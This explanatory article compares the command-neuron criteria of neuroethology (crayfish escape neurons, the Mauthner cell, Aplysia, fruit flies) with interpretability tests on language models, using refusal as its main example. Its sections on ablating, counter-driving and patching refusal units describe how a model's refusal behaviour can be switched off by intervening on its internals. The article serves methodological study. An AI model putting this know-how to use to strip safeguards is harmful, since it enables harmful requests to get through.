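# Necessity and sufficiency tests for claims that one neural feature controls a language model's behaviour

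## The command neuron criteria and how they translate to a language model

A command neuron is a nerve cell whose activity is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. The term is used in neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of natural behaviour, mostly for small animals in which one identifiable cell seems to set off a whole action, such as an escape. Researchers who study the internal workings of large language models now similarly claim that one neuron, one learned feature or one direction in a model's internal activity controls some behaviour. Most often the behaviour is refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, usually because the request looks harmful. In 1978, biologists set out demanding criteria for showing that a single unit controls a behaviour, and they have argued about those criteria ever since.

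### The 1978 criteria

Before 1978, the term "command neuron" had no agreed meaning. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, complained that most authors called a cell a command neuron solely because stimulating it produced some behaviour, a test that ignores what the cell does in the animal's ordinary life. The complaint grew out of their own laboratory work. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990), in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, recalled a giant cell in the sea slug *Aplysia* whose wide connections made it look like an ideal candidate. Stimulating it altered activity that was already under way but never evoked a behaviour. Some authors still called cells of this type command neurons, because the matching cells in related molluscs could evoke behaviour.

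Their stricter definition requires both necessity and sufficiency, and it comes with three tests. The experimenter records the cell while presenting a stimulus and while the animal carries out a well-specified behaviour. The experimenter then removes the cell and shows that the stimulus no longer produces the response (necessity). Finally, the experimenter fires the cell in its normal pattern and shows that the complete response follows (sufficiency). The cell fails the sufficiency test if it has to fire far harder than it ever does in life to produce the response, or if it produces only part of the response, such as one twitch of an escape. The recording has to come first because it establishes the cell's normal pattern.

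When a group of neurons meets both criteria as a whole but its members individually do not, Kupfermann and Weiss call the group a command system. A member is a command element if firing it in its normal pattern elicits part of the behaviour. It is a modulatory element if firing it alone elicits none of the behaviour but it changes what the other members produce, which is roughly what the *Aplysia* cell does. In larger nervous systems, a group is more likely than a single cell to meet both criteria. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, a study of zebrafish larvae, claims only that its cells form a command system, because neurons in such animals can compensate for one another and single cells are therefore unlikely to pass the necessity test.

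Motojiro and Motoyuki Yoshihara objected in 2018 that "necessary and sufficient" in formal logic means two things are equivalent, which no experiment on a gene or a cell can establish. They proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that biologists use the words as shorthand for the results of two separate experiments, one that removes a function and one that adds to it. These results can differ, because a gene may be sufficient but not necessary if it has a redundant partner, or necessary but not sufficient if it works only in combination with others.

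That reply deals with the logic but not with context. Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, points out that a mouse needs lungs and vocal cords to cry, however active its brainstem is. Many conditions are sufficient for a behaviour only in combination, so a claim that one of them is sufficient assumes that the others are in place. For a language model, these other conditions include the prompt, any standing instructions placed before it, and the rest of the network. A result on one set of prompts therefore supports a claim only about prompts of that sort.

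### What a unit is inside a transformer

Most current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. In the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out some rescaling steps, the stream *h* after layer ℓ is

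h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. So the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the final sum.

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP block. The block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ maps the stream to a longer hidden list, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back. Each entry is a neuron, and its value at a token position is its activity there. An active neuron adds its own fixed column of W₂, scaled by that activity. Because σ acts on each entry separately, neurons are distinct units of the architecture, and in this respect they are the closest thing in a model to a cell. But neurons are often polysemantic. Barez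 and colleagues describe how one such neuron may respond to several concepts that look unrelated. Removing it can therefore disturb behaviours that have nothing to do with refusal.

A direction is a fixed vector *r* in the residual stream, here of length one. Its activity is the projection r·h, which measures how far the stream's vector h points along *r*. No operation in the stream favours particular axes, so a researcher has to find the direction from data, for instance by comparing the stream on harmful and harmless prompts. A direction also has no boundary separating it from its neighbours, like the membrane that lets two anatomists agree on which cell they are looking at. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

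From here on, a feature means a unit learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that converts the model's activity *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds *h* as Dz. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in *z*. The penalty keeps most entries at zero. Feature *j* has activity z_j and corresponds to the vector d_j, column *j* of D. Many features are easier to interpret than neurons, but Barez and colleagues list several known failures of the method: features may duplicate one another, split into finer ones, or differ when training starts from another random seed. Because of duplication, zeroing one feature may leave a near-copy active.

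### Removing a unit and driving it

Ablation removes a unit by replacing its activity with a neutral value, most simply zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this step for a feature as z_j ← 0. For a direction, the equivalent is to subtract the projection, h ← h − (r·h)r. Later layers can add the direction back, so thorough removal requires repeating the subtraction at every layer and token position.

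Setting a unit's activity to zero can leave part of its signal in place. Suppose a direction's projection averages 12 on harmful prompts and −6 on harmless ones. Zero is then a third of the way from the harmless level to the harmful one. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the unit's activity with its mean over a set of prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammatical agreement, uses mean ablation to test necessity: a component counts as necessary if ablating it brings the model's preference for the correct continuation close to zero. The choice of prompts matters, because a mean over harmful prompts alone would hold a refusal unit at its refusing level and remove nothing.

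The opposite manipulation is to drive the unit, either by adding to its activity or by pinning it. Adding shifts the activity from its current value, written a ← a + αd_j in the textbook's notation, where *a* is the model's activity and α sets the size of the shift. Pinning fixes the activity at a chosen value whatever the input. *WASD* (2026) defines sufficiency by pinning. A set of neurons held at specified values is a sufficient condition for an output if the output persists reliably enough to pass a chosen threshold. Activation patching pins the activity at a value copied from a run on another prompt.

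Adding and pinning can also force a unit to a value opposed to its natural activity. This is called counter-driving, and it does more than remove the unit's activity. If refusals disappear under counter-driving, the unit may have been producing them, or the intervention may have been strong enough to block refusals that other units were producing.

| Test | In an animal | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
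| Recording | Record the cell during the stimulus and the behaviour | Read the unit's activity on prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers |
| Removal | Destroy or silence the cell, then present the stimulus | Set the unit to a neutral value, give harmful prompts and count refusals |
| Stimulation | Fire the cell in its normal pattern without the stimulus | Raise the unit to the level it has during ordinary refusals, give harmless prompts and count refusals |

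Two entries in the table need interpretation. The "normal pattern" of a unit in a model includes the layers and token positions at which the unit is ordinarily active, as well as the size of its activation. A vector added at every position may therefore depart from the normal pattern even when its size is right. The "complete" response should be a coherent refusal that fits the request. A reply that opens with an apology and then answers the question is only a fragment of the behaviour, like the twitch.

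### From a verdict to a rate

The 1978 tests have yes-or-no results. A chat model receives an enormous variety of prompts, and few interventions affect all of them alike, so reporting two rates is more informative. The removal rate is the share of harmful prompts, among those the intact model refuses, that it answers once the unit is removed. The stimulation rate is the share of harmless prompts, among those the intact model answers, that it refuses once a researcher drives the unit.

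These rates have a precedent in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecology paper, sets out two quantities from that work. Let X be 1 when the cause is present and Y be 1 when the outcome occurs, and let Y₀ be the outcome without the cause and Y₁ the outcome with it. The probability of necessary causation is P(Y₀ = 0 | Y = 1, X = 1), the chance that an outcome which occurred with the cause present would not have occurred without it. The probability of sufficient causation is P(Y₁ = 1 | Y = 0, X = 0), the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent.

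An ecologist has to estimate such numbers because each animal has only one history. A researcher with a language model can run the same prompt with and without the intervention and compare the replies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and argue that it requires a model of what the experimenter holds fixed. Comparing the two runs shows what happens under the chosen intervention, but not whether zeroing or averaging is the right way to represent the unit's absence.

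In an invented example of how the rates work, a model receives 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Without intervention, it refuses 180 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. The activation of a unit U averages 12 on the harmful prompts the model refuses and 2 on the harmless prompts it answers, and it never exceeds 15.

To remove U, a researcher holds it at 2. The model then answers 135 of the 180 harmful prompts that it used to refuse, a removal rate of 75%. It also refuses 5 of the 20 that it used to answer. The overall refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore falls from 90% to 25%. This drop of 65 percentage points is a net figure, with the 5 new refusals subtracted from the 135 lost ones. To stimulate U, the researcher holds it at 12 on the 190 harmless prompts that the model answered. The model refuses 114 of them, a stimulation rate of 60%. As a control, the researcher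 treats a randomly chosen unit in the same way. This removes 9 of the 180 refusals (5%) and produces 4 new ones on the 190 harmless prompts (2%), so general disturbance does not explain most of U's effect.

On a strict reading, U is not a command neuron, because the model still refuses 45 prompts when U is removed and still answers 76 harmless prompts when U is stimulated. The rates support the weaker claim that U contributes heavily to refusal on these prompts and that something else contributes too. The researcher could raise the stimulation rate to 98% by pinning U at 40, but 40 is far outside the unit's natural range, so that result would not count towards the 1978 criterion.

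Rates computed from recordings alone resemble the results of intervention tests but mean something different. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a probabilistic version in which P(y|x) measures how sufficient x is for y, and P(x|y) how necessary. Suppose U counts as active whenever it exceeds 1, and is active on 360 of the 400 prompts, including 181 of the 190 that the model refuses. Its necessity score is then 95%. Yet the model also refuses 9 of the 40 prompts where U is inactive, so it answers only 78% of them. "Every refusal comes with an active unit" and "without an active unit there is no refusal" are logically equivalent, but the share of cases in which each holds can differ. A unit that is active on nearly every prompt will score high on the first even if it has nothing to do with refusal. Neither number involves an intervention, so neither can replace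 the removal test.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

In the 1978 sense, a unit is sufficient if its activity produces the whole behaviour. Much work on language models uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean that intervening on the unit is enough to change the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues write this weaker claim as an inequality between the model's average output when an intervention sets the units S to new values and its average output when unmodified. If stimulation raises refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 9%, the inequality holds even though the model still doesn't refuse 91% of them. An intervention that abolishes refusal also satisfies the inequality, so a successful removal can count as evidence of "sufficiency" in the weaker sense, although in the 1978 scheme it bears on necessity.

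*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses the word in another way, for a group of neurons that preserves the model's prediction when the researchers zero almost all the other MLP neurons in the same stretch of layers. This tests whether those other neurons can be removed while the model still receives its usual prompt.

When adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues regard the vector as a control handle. An experimenter can use it to cause refusal, but the model may or may not use it when it refuses without intervention. Kupfermann and Weiss raised a similar objection to the physiology of the 1970s, when researchers would call a cell a command neuron just because stimulating it with an electrode produced a response. Such loose wording is also common in interpretability research. Joshi and colleagues annotated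 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame the field's young vocabulary and do not call the findings themselves unreliable.

### Where removal misleads

Suppose that U and a second unit, V, can each produce refusal without the other, and that both are active on a harmful prompt. If either is removed, the other still produces the refusal, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removes one unit at a time finds no effect and may conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Such redundancy is common in neural networks, so the paper predicts that methods based on ablation will miss many components. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also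 concludes that when a behaviour survives an ablation, this does not prove that the ablated part had no role.

Removing units together addresses this problem. In the invented example, suppose that removing V alone eliminates 18 of the 180 refusals, while removing U and V together eliminates 176. The single removals account for at most 135 + 18 = 153 of these, so at least 23 refusals persist when either unit is removed alone but disappear when both are removed. This argument depends on the prompts. If V were inactive on some class of harmful requests, and stayed inactive after U's removal, U would be necessary for refusing those requests even though V could in principle produce the refusals.

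Anderson and Sternberg note that an animal may take days or weeks to recover from a lesion, which gives other circuits time to compensate. They also note that fast, reversible silencing sometimes reveals an effect where a lesion of the same structure does not. A language model's weights do not change between runs, so slow recovery cannot hide an effect, although redundancy within a single run still can.

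Removal can also make a unit look more important than it is. Anderson and Sternberg give the example of a car, which does not move without petrol but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. Petrol is permissive, whereas the accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder changes the speed. A unit that a model needs to write any coherent reply would be permissive for refusal. Removing it would abolish refusals along with all other coherent replies, and only the stimulation test would distinguish it from a unit that causes refusal.

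### Five questions for each case

Any claim that a unit controls a model's behaviour raises five questions. Four come from the 1978 paper. The question about specificity is an addition, because none of the three original tests measures what else an intervention changes.

1. **Is the unit active when the behaviour occurs?** Kupfermann and Weiss put recording first, and models show why. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recounts a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a patched direction combined a part that tracked a concept without affecting the output and a part that could affect the output but ordinarily lay dormant. Patching changed the model's answer through a route that the model had not been using.

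2. **Was the unit truly removed?** The removal test is from 1978, but the word "truly" is new. A physiologist who destroys a cell cannot leave it firing in reverse, whereas a researcher can easily counter-drive a direction and call the result an ablation. Near-copies of a feature, or later layers that add the direction back, cause the opposite error.

3. **Was it driven within its natural range?** This restates the requirement of a "normal pattern", with layers and token positions included.

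4. **Was the effect specific?** A model that can no longer write sentences also no longer refuses. The intervention should change refusal and leave other abilities intact, and a random unit given the same treatment should do much less.

5. **Is it one unit or a group?** The command system is the 1978 answer for groups, and a group has to pass both tests as a whole. Anderson and Sternberg add that when researchers silence and stimulate a whole population, different members may be responsible for the two results. They give the example of a pair of neurons that controls feeding in the fruit fly, where activating one of the pair might be enough to start feeding while preventing it might take the silencing of both.

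## Escape neurons in crayfish and fish

The idea of a command neuron came from the crayfish, which escapes danger by snapping its abdomen under its body and shooting away through the water. Four giant nerve fibres, a medial pair and a lateral pair, run along its nerve cord. In an adult they are 100 to 200 micrometres thick near the brain, so a physiologist can see them under an ordinary light microscope and stimulate them one at a time. According to the review *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (2022), C. A. G. Wiersma separated each fibre from the surrounding tissue in 1938 and found that a single electrical stimulus to any of the four made the tail flex in an all-or-nothing response. When he cut the nerve roots that carry the signal to the tail muscles, stimulating the fibres no longer made the tail flex.

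The term "command neuron" came later, from a 1964 paper by Wiersma and Ikeda on interneurons "commanding" the movements of the swimmerets, small limbs that beat rhythmically under the abdomen. Researchers then extended it to neurons that trigger other actions, such as changes of posture and defensive displays.

### One spike, one tail flip

The lateral giants respond to a sudden tap on the abdomen. Fine hairs on the tail excite sensory neurons, which excite the lateral giant both directly and through interneurons. The giant reaches its firing threshold most easily when many of these inputs arrive together, as they do in an abrupt attack. It then usually fires a single spike, a brief electrical pulse, which excites motor neurons that jack-knife the tail and pitch the animal upwards and forwards. The medial giants respond to threats near the head and bend every abdominal segment, which throws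 the animal straight backwards.

A spike in a lateral giant also silences stretch receptors that would otherwise trigger a reflex against the bend, and it stops the giant from firing again for tens of milliseconds. Herberholz and colleagues found in 2019 that the spike also extends a pair of scales on the head, which reach full extension just as the tail reaches full flexion. One spike therefore produces a coordinated act, but not the return to a straight posture, which depends on sensory feedback from the bend. For the lateral giants, the "complete response" in the 1978 definition therefore has to mean the bend alone.

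In 1972, Wine and Krasne implanted electrodes in freely moving crayfish and confirmed that the giant neurons fire during natural escapes. Taps to the abdomen fired the lateral giants and taps to the head fired the medial giants, and the tail flip came about 4 milliseconds after the stimulus. A giant neuron usually fires only one spike during an escape, so an experimenter can easily reproduce the pattern.

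Olson and Krasne (1981), in *The crayfish lateral giants as command neurons for escape behavior*, then applied both of the 1978 tests to the lateral giants. Firing the neurons directly produced this type of tail flip, so they passed the test for sufficiency. They also passed the test for necessity, because a stimulus that would normally have triggered the flip failed to do so when the experimenters injected current to keep the neurons from firing.

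The lateral giants that passed the two tests are a group of cells that normally fire together, not a single cell. Each lateral giant is a chain of neurons, one per body segment, joined so tightly by electrical synapses that a spike runs through the whole chain. The left and right chains also excite each other. When Wiersma stimulated one in 1947, he recorded spikes in both.

### Escapes that bypass the giant fibres

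Crayfish can also flip their tails without using their giant neurons. Wine and Krasne found that gradual stimuli were the most likely to produce these non-giant escapes, which began after about 200 milliseconds and varied in direction and angle. The circuit behind them is much less well understood. It appears to contain many interneurons with different connections to the motor neurons, and the mix of active interneurons seems to determine where the animal goes. A strong tap often produces a single giant-driven flip followed by a bout of non-giant swimming.

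So whether the lateral giants are necessary depends on how the experimenter defines the behaviour. They are necessary for the fast, upward flip that follows a tap on the abdomen, but not for escape in general, because a crayfish whose giants stay silent can still swim away. Kupfermann and Weiss had asked for "a well specified behavior". If the behaviour were defined broadly as escape, the lateral giants would fail the removal test in the same animals.

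Herberholz and colleagues put juvenile crayfish in an aquarium with dragonfly nymphs, which hunt them, and identified the active circuit from the electrical field that each kind of tail flip creates in the water. The crayfish escaped 44 to 50% of the attacks that triggered a giant-driven flip, but 20% of those that triggered a non-giant one. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* attributes the gap to non-giant flips taking twice as long to begin in these encounters. The location of the attack may also have contributed, since non-giant flips mostly followed strikes to the middle of the body.

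### The Mauthner cell

A fish has two Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. They are the largest neurons known in any vertebrate brain. Each sends its axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, across the midline and down the spinal cord. A single spike in the left cell contracts the muscles on the right, so the fish bends into a C shape and kicks away from the threat. In *The neural mechanism for directional escape in the goldfish*, Eaton, Guzik and Casagrand (1995) say that the two cells play the major role in setting the initial direction of the escape, but are part of a larger network in the brainstem.

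The stimulation test gives a mixed result. *Direct activation of the Mauthner cell by electric field pulses* reports that electrical pulses make fish escape extremely quickly. Imaging in zebrafish showed that the pulses reliably activated the Mauthner cell and rarely fired other neurons that project from the brainstem to the spinal cord. The cell still responded when drugs blocked synaptic transmission, which indicates that the pulses acted on it directly. But firing a Mauthner cell alone makes the fish turn less strongly than in a natural escape. Experiments by Kohashi and Oda (2008) suggest that the turn is weaker because the cell's homologues are not firing. These two smaller but similar cells, MiD2cm and MiD3cm, sit in the next segments of the hindbrain, and an escape is stronger when one of them fires along with the Mauthner cell.

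For decades, the Mauthner cell seemed to fail the removal test. In 1982, Eaton, Lavender and Wieland reported that goldfish with Mauthner lesions still made fast starts, though with a longer latency. In his dissertation, *Command and the Neural Causation of Behavior* (1988), Randolf DiDomenico reported that goldfish that had lost both cells still showed the full range of escapes and performed as well as intact fish. In *Decrease in occurrence of fast startle responses after selective Mauthner cell ablation* (1999), Zottoli, Newman, Rieff and colleagues found that such goldfish startled less often, and proposed that the Mauthner cell helps bring other neurons in the network to threshold.

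The homologues could explain the surviving escapes. Liu and Fetcho (1999), in *Laser ablations reveal functional relationships of segmental hindbrain neurons in zebrafish*, destroyed the three types of cell in different combinations. Killing only the Mauthner cell impaired escapes from a touch on the tail but not from a touch on the head. Killing all three types abolished fast escapes from both. Kohashi and Oda's recordings from intact fish fit this pattern. After a touch to the ear or tail, the Mauthner cell and its homologues fired and the fish bent about 4 milliseconds later. After a touch to the nose, the homologues fired without the Mauthner cell, and an otherwise indistinguishable escape began after 8 to 10 milliseconds. On this evidence, the Mauthner cell was part of a command system rather than a command neuron by itself.

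### What the earlier lesions left behind

In *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain forever abolishes an essential behavior*, Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020) suspected that earlier experimenters had not removed the whole cell. Most had checked that the cell body was gone but not whether the axon had died with it. Hecker and colleagues destroyed the cell body in zebrafish larvae with a laser, then watched the axon decay under a microscope for up to two days while testing the same larvae's escapes. A loudspeaker delivered a sudden vibration and a camera filmed the response at 3,000 frames a second. The vibration also activated the two homologues, so they had a chance to compensate for the missing cell.

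In five larvae, the team removed only one of the two Mauthner cells. Each fish then served as its own control, because the remaining cell could still drive turns to one side, while general damage from the laser would have affected both sides. Escapes to the side with the working response matched those of 18 untreated larvae in latency and frequency. Escapes to the other side were slower and less frequent, with 43 across the five larvae compared with 138.

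The team sorted larvae by how much of the cell was left and compared the escapes that would have used the cell. The decisive part of the axon was the initial segment, a short stretch next to the cell body that receives its own inputs.

| What remained of the cell | Escapes measured | Speed of response | Chance of responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 258, from 9 larvae | Fast | Normal |
| Initial segment and axon, no cell body | 15, from 4 larvae | Fast | Much reduced |
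| Rest of the axon, no initial segment | 22, from 7 larvae | Slow only | Much reduced |
| Nothing | 77, from 13 larvae | Slow only | Much reduced |

A fish without the cell body could therefore still make a fast escape, as earlier studies had reported. The crucial second row of the table covers only 15 escapes, but a larger comparison, of 406 escapes with an initial segment and 100 without, gave the same result. The initial segment disappeared at widely varying times across larvae, at least 20 hours apart. Its absence predicted the loss of fast escapes, but the time since the laser treatment did not.

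Partial removal may even have made the surviving part more effective. Hecker and colleagues note that the huge cell body probably drains away some of the current that enters at the initial segment, so without it the same inputs would excite the axon more strongly. They also describe a similar case in the retina. Laser ablation had suggested that the eye can detect the direction of movement without starburst amacrine cells, but a genetic method that completely removed the cells impaired that ability.

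The loss was permanent. The team raised 13 fish with one missing Mauthner cell for at least five months and tested them as adults, without knowing which cell was missing. Escapes that would have used that cell were still less frequent, later and slower. To test whether this affected survival, the team put four larvae without Mauthner cells and four intact larvae in a tank with a hungry damselfly nymph, a natural predator, and repeated this with 11 groups. Over seven hours, the nymphs caught significantly more larvae without the cells than intact ones. Destroying two neurons elsewhere in the brain had no such effect.

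These results show that the Mauthner cell is necessary for the fastest escapes from a sudden vibration, in the direction that the cell controls. It is not necessary for escape in general, because the operated fish still made slow escapes. *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* traces a slower, more variable type of escape to a separate group of neurons, a division much like the one between giant and non-giant escapes in the crayfish. The results also don't cover every stimulus. Hecker and colleagues found no sign that the homologues compensate for a missing Mauthner cell, but they tested vibration, and Kohashi and Oda had recorded escapes from a touch on the nose in which the Mauthner cell never fired. The weaker turn after direct stimulation is still evidence against the cell's sufficiency.

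### The cell that prompted the definition

Weiss, Cohen and Kupfermann showed that the giant serotonin-releasing cell in *Aplysia* that prompted the 1978 paper only modulates the mouth muscles the animal uses for feeding. If they had relied on the cell's size and wiring, they would have wrongly classed it as a command neuron. It has wide connections, acts in different ways on different target cells and, unusually, sends axons to the muscles themselves.

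Later work on feeding in *Aplysia* found cells that can start the behaviour, but only under certain conditions. *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated Determines the Type of Feeding Motor* (Evans, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes one called CBI-2, which can trigger the motor pattern for taking in food. The first few rounds of stimulation produce only a poorly defined version of the pattern. It improves with repetition, partly because chemical messengers released by earlier stimulation keep acting. A cell could therefore fail a single trial of the stimulation test even though it would pass after several. Several such neurons are also often active together when an animal starts to feed.

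### Arguments over the definition

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 1978 paper with replies from other researchers and returned to the subject in 1986. Kupfermann and Weiss recalled that the first exchange was mostly about whether such a narrow definition was useful. They had already warned in the 1978 paper that labelling a cell a command neuron may get in the way of discovering the complex causes of a behaviour.

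Some biologists thought the definition excluded too much. Janis Weeks called her 1986 commentary "The command neuron concept: Good in theory, difficult to justify in practice". She and William Kristan had shown that a single neuron in the medicinal leech can start and sustain swimming. The leech has copies of that neuron in several segments, so removing one leaves others that can do the same job. Each copy therefore fails a strict necessity test, even though any of them can make the animal swim.

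Ronald Hoy raised the opposite possibility, asking in his title whether the criteria "define only command neurons". He and Thomas Nolen had studied a cricket neuron that responds to ultrasound, the sound of a hunting bat. Firing the neuron makes a flying cricket steer away, and silencing it abolishes the steering response to ultrasound. The same activity does not produce this response when the cricket is not flying, so the neuron meets both criteria only during flight. The neuron is part of the hearing system, close to the ear. Passing the tests may therefore show that a signal has to go through a cell, without showing that the decision to act is made there.

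Other critics wanted to give up the search for commanding cells. Jenny Kien had already proposed an alternative to the command concept for locust walking, and in 1986 she asked whether labels such as "command system" were still useful. Eaton and DiDomenico's *Command and the Neural Causation of Behavior* argues that necessity and sufficiency tests readily produce both false positives and false negatives, and that command is a changing property of a whole system and need not reside in any single structure. Its evidence was the goldfish that escaped normally without Mauthner cells. Hecker and colleagues have since weakened that evidence, because a surviving initial segment could have driven the escapes. But an undetected remnant of a cell can also cause a false negative, so their finding supports the paper's criticism of the method.

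Kupfermann and Weiss replied to the second round in *Command performance* (1986). Four years later, they conceded that their definition had problems, but noted that several investigators had found it useful. They thought other researchers cited the paper mainly for its method, because it set out a clear way to examine what one neuron contributes to behaviour.

The dispute returned in 2018, when the Yoshiharas objected to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". A *Nature* editorial, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), put its use at about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience. The Yoshiharas also complained that requiring both necessity and sufficiency is so strict that biologists had failed to recognise real command neurons, such as the Mauthner cell. According to a neuroscience blog post, *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient"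 neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018), they accepted only three neurons as meeting both conditions, one each in lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. Two years later, experiments by Hecker and colleagues suggested that incomplete lesions, as well as a strict definition, had kept the Mauthner cell off such lists.

A broader objection is that these tests explain little even when their results are correct. In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin argues that neuroscientists have come to treat a successful intervention as an explanation. Lindsay makes a similar point in The Transmitter: early work on command neurons used circuits only a synapse or two away from a simple movement, and for complex behaviour she would prefer a model of how the whole system changes over time. Work on crayfish partly answers this objection. Once the lateral giants had passed both tests, researchers knew where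 to look, and they explained the escape response by mapping almost the entire circuit around these neurons, from the hairs on the tail to the muscles.

### Command neurons in the fruit fly

Genetic tools now let biologists run both tests on small, identified groups of cells in freely moving flies. *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity for the Functional Dissection of Neural Circuits* describes a search for command neurons in which researchers gave different sets of neurons ion channels that open when the temperature changes, then warmed or cooled the flies and filmed them. In one strain, the temperature change triggered the whole feeding sequence, in which the fly extends its proboscis, pumps with its throat muscles and withdraws the proboscis.

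Flood and colleagues, including Motojiro Yoshihara, reported in 2013 that a single pair of neurons in the fly's brain controls this sequence. Activating the pair produced the whole sequence, and silencing or destroying it stopped flies from feeding on sugar. The neurons responded to food only in hungry flies, as one would expect of cells that start feeding. The pair passes both tests, but one neuron alone does not, because activating or destroying just one made the fly feed lopsidedly. Normal, symmetrical feeding therefore takes both neurons, which answers Anderson and Sternberg's doubt about the pair.

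Another candidate is "moonwalker", a neuron that carries signals from the fly's brain to its equivalent of a spinal cord. A review, *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, describes it as necessary and sufficient for walking backwards. But in one imaging study that the review cites, about 60% of the recorded neurons of this class took part in ordinary walking, which suggests that control of ordinary walking is spread across many neurons.

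*Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, published in 2024, found that the two arrangements can overlap. When stimulated, several neurons that biologists had believed to drive a behaviour alone activated many others of their class. Neurons with few such partners could produce simple, stereotyped movements by themselves, but those with many needed the rest of the network to produce the complete behaviour, even though the experimenter had stimulated only one cell type.

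## Activation patching on a circuit of two units

Activation patching means running a language model on two prompts and copying a unit's activity from one run into the other. It lets researchers both silence a unit and replay its exact natural activity, which physiologists can rarely do with a cell in the same animal. Much of the evidence that a unit controls a model's behaviour comes from this method. A circuit of two units is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows most of what patching can and cannot establish.

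### Two directions of patching

The two prompts should differ only in the respect under study. The clean prompt produces the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. For refusal, the clean prompt might ask how to build a bomb and the corrupted one how to build a birdhouse. The researcher saves a unit's activity from the run on one prompt, substitutes it for the same unit's activity in the run on the other, and lets the later layers compute as usual.

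Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of copying are not symmetric. Restoring a unit, which they call denoising, copies its activity from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether that activity is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Knocking a unit out, which they call noising, copies its activity from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the original activity was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Restoring resembles the stimulation test of 1978, and knocking out resembles the removal test. The copied values come from real runs, so a single patched neuron stays within its natural range.

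A normalised score makes results comparable:

effect = (patched output − baseline output) / (full output − baseline output).

The baseline is the ordinary output of the run that receives the patch, and the full output is that of the run that supplies the activity. An effect of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved the output to the other prompt's value. The output is usually a logit difference, the model's raw score for one next token minus its score for another. If this is −2 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, and restoring a unit raises it to 1, the effect is 3/5, or 0.6.

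Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can also raise the logit difference, by lowering the logit of the wrong answer that the model favours on the corrupted prompt. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

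### Either unit or both

Suppose units A and B are both at 1 on the clean prompt and at 0 on the corrupted one. If either unit is enough for the behaviour, the output is the larger of the two, max(A, B). If the behaviour needs both, the output is the smaller, min(A, B). If each unit contributes half, the output is their average, (A + B)/2. Without patching, the output in all three cases is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

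| Circuit | Output after restoring A | Effect of restoring A | Output after knocking out A | Effect of knocking out A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed: min(A, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half: (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the either-unit circuit, restoring A has the full effect, but knocking it out has no effect because B is still active. In the both-unit circuit, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction would call A all-important in one circuit and irrelevant in the other, and patching in the other direction would reverse both conclusions. Patching in one direction therefore cannot support a claim that a unit is "necessary and sufficient".

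Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They point out that most automated circuit searches rely on knocking out, which can miss members of an OR gate. Comparing the results of a knock-out search and a restoring search separates the three types. A connection that only the knock-out search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the restoring search finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. This works only if the two searches are equally sensitive, because a mismatch misclassifies some ADDER connections. In the models they studied, OR gates mostly joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates joined different functions that a task required.

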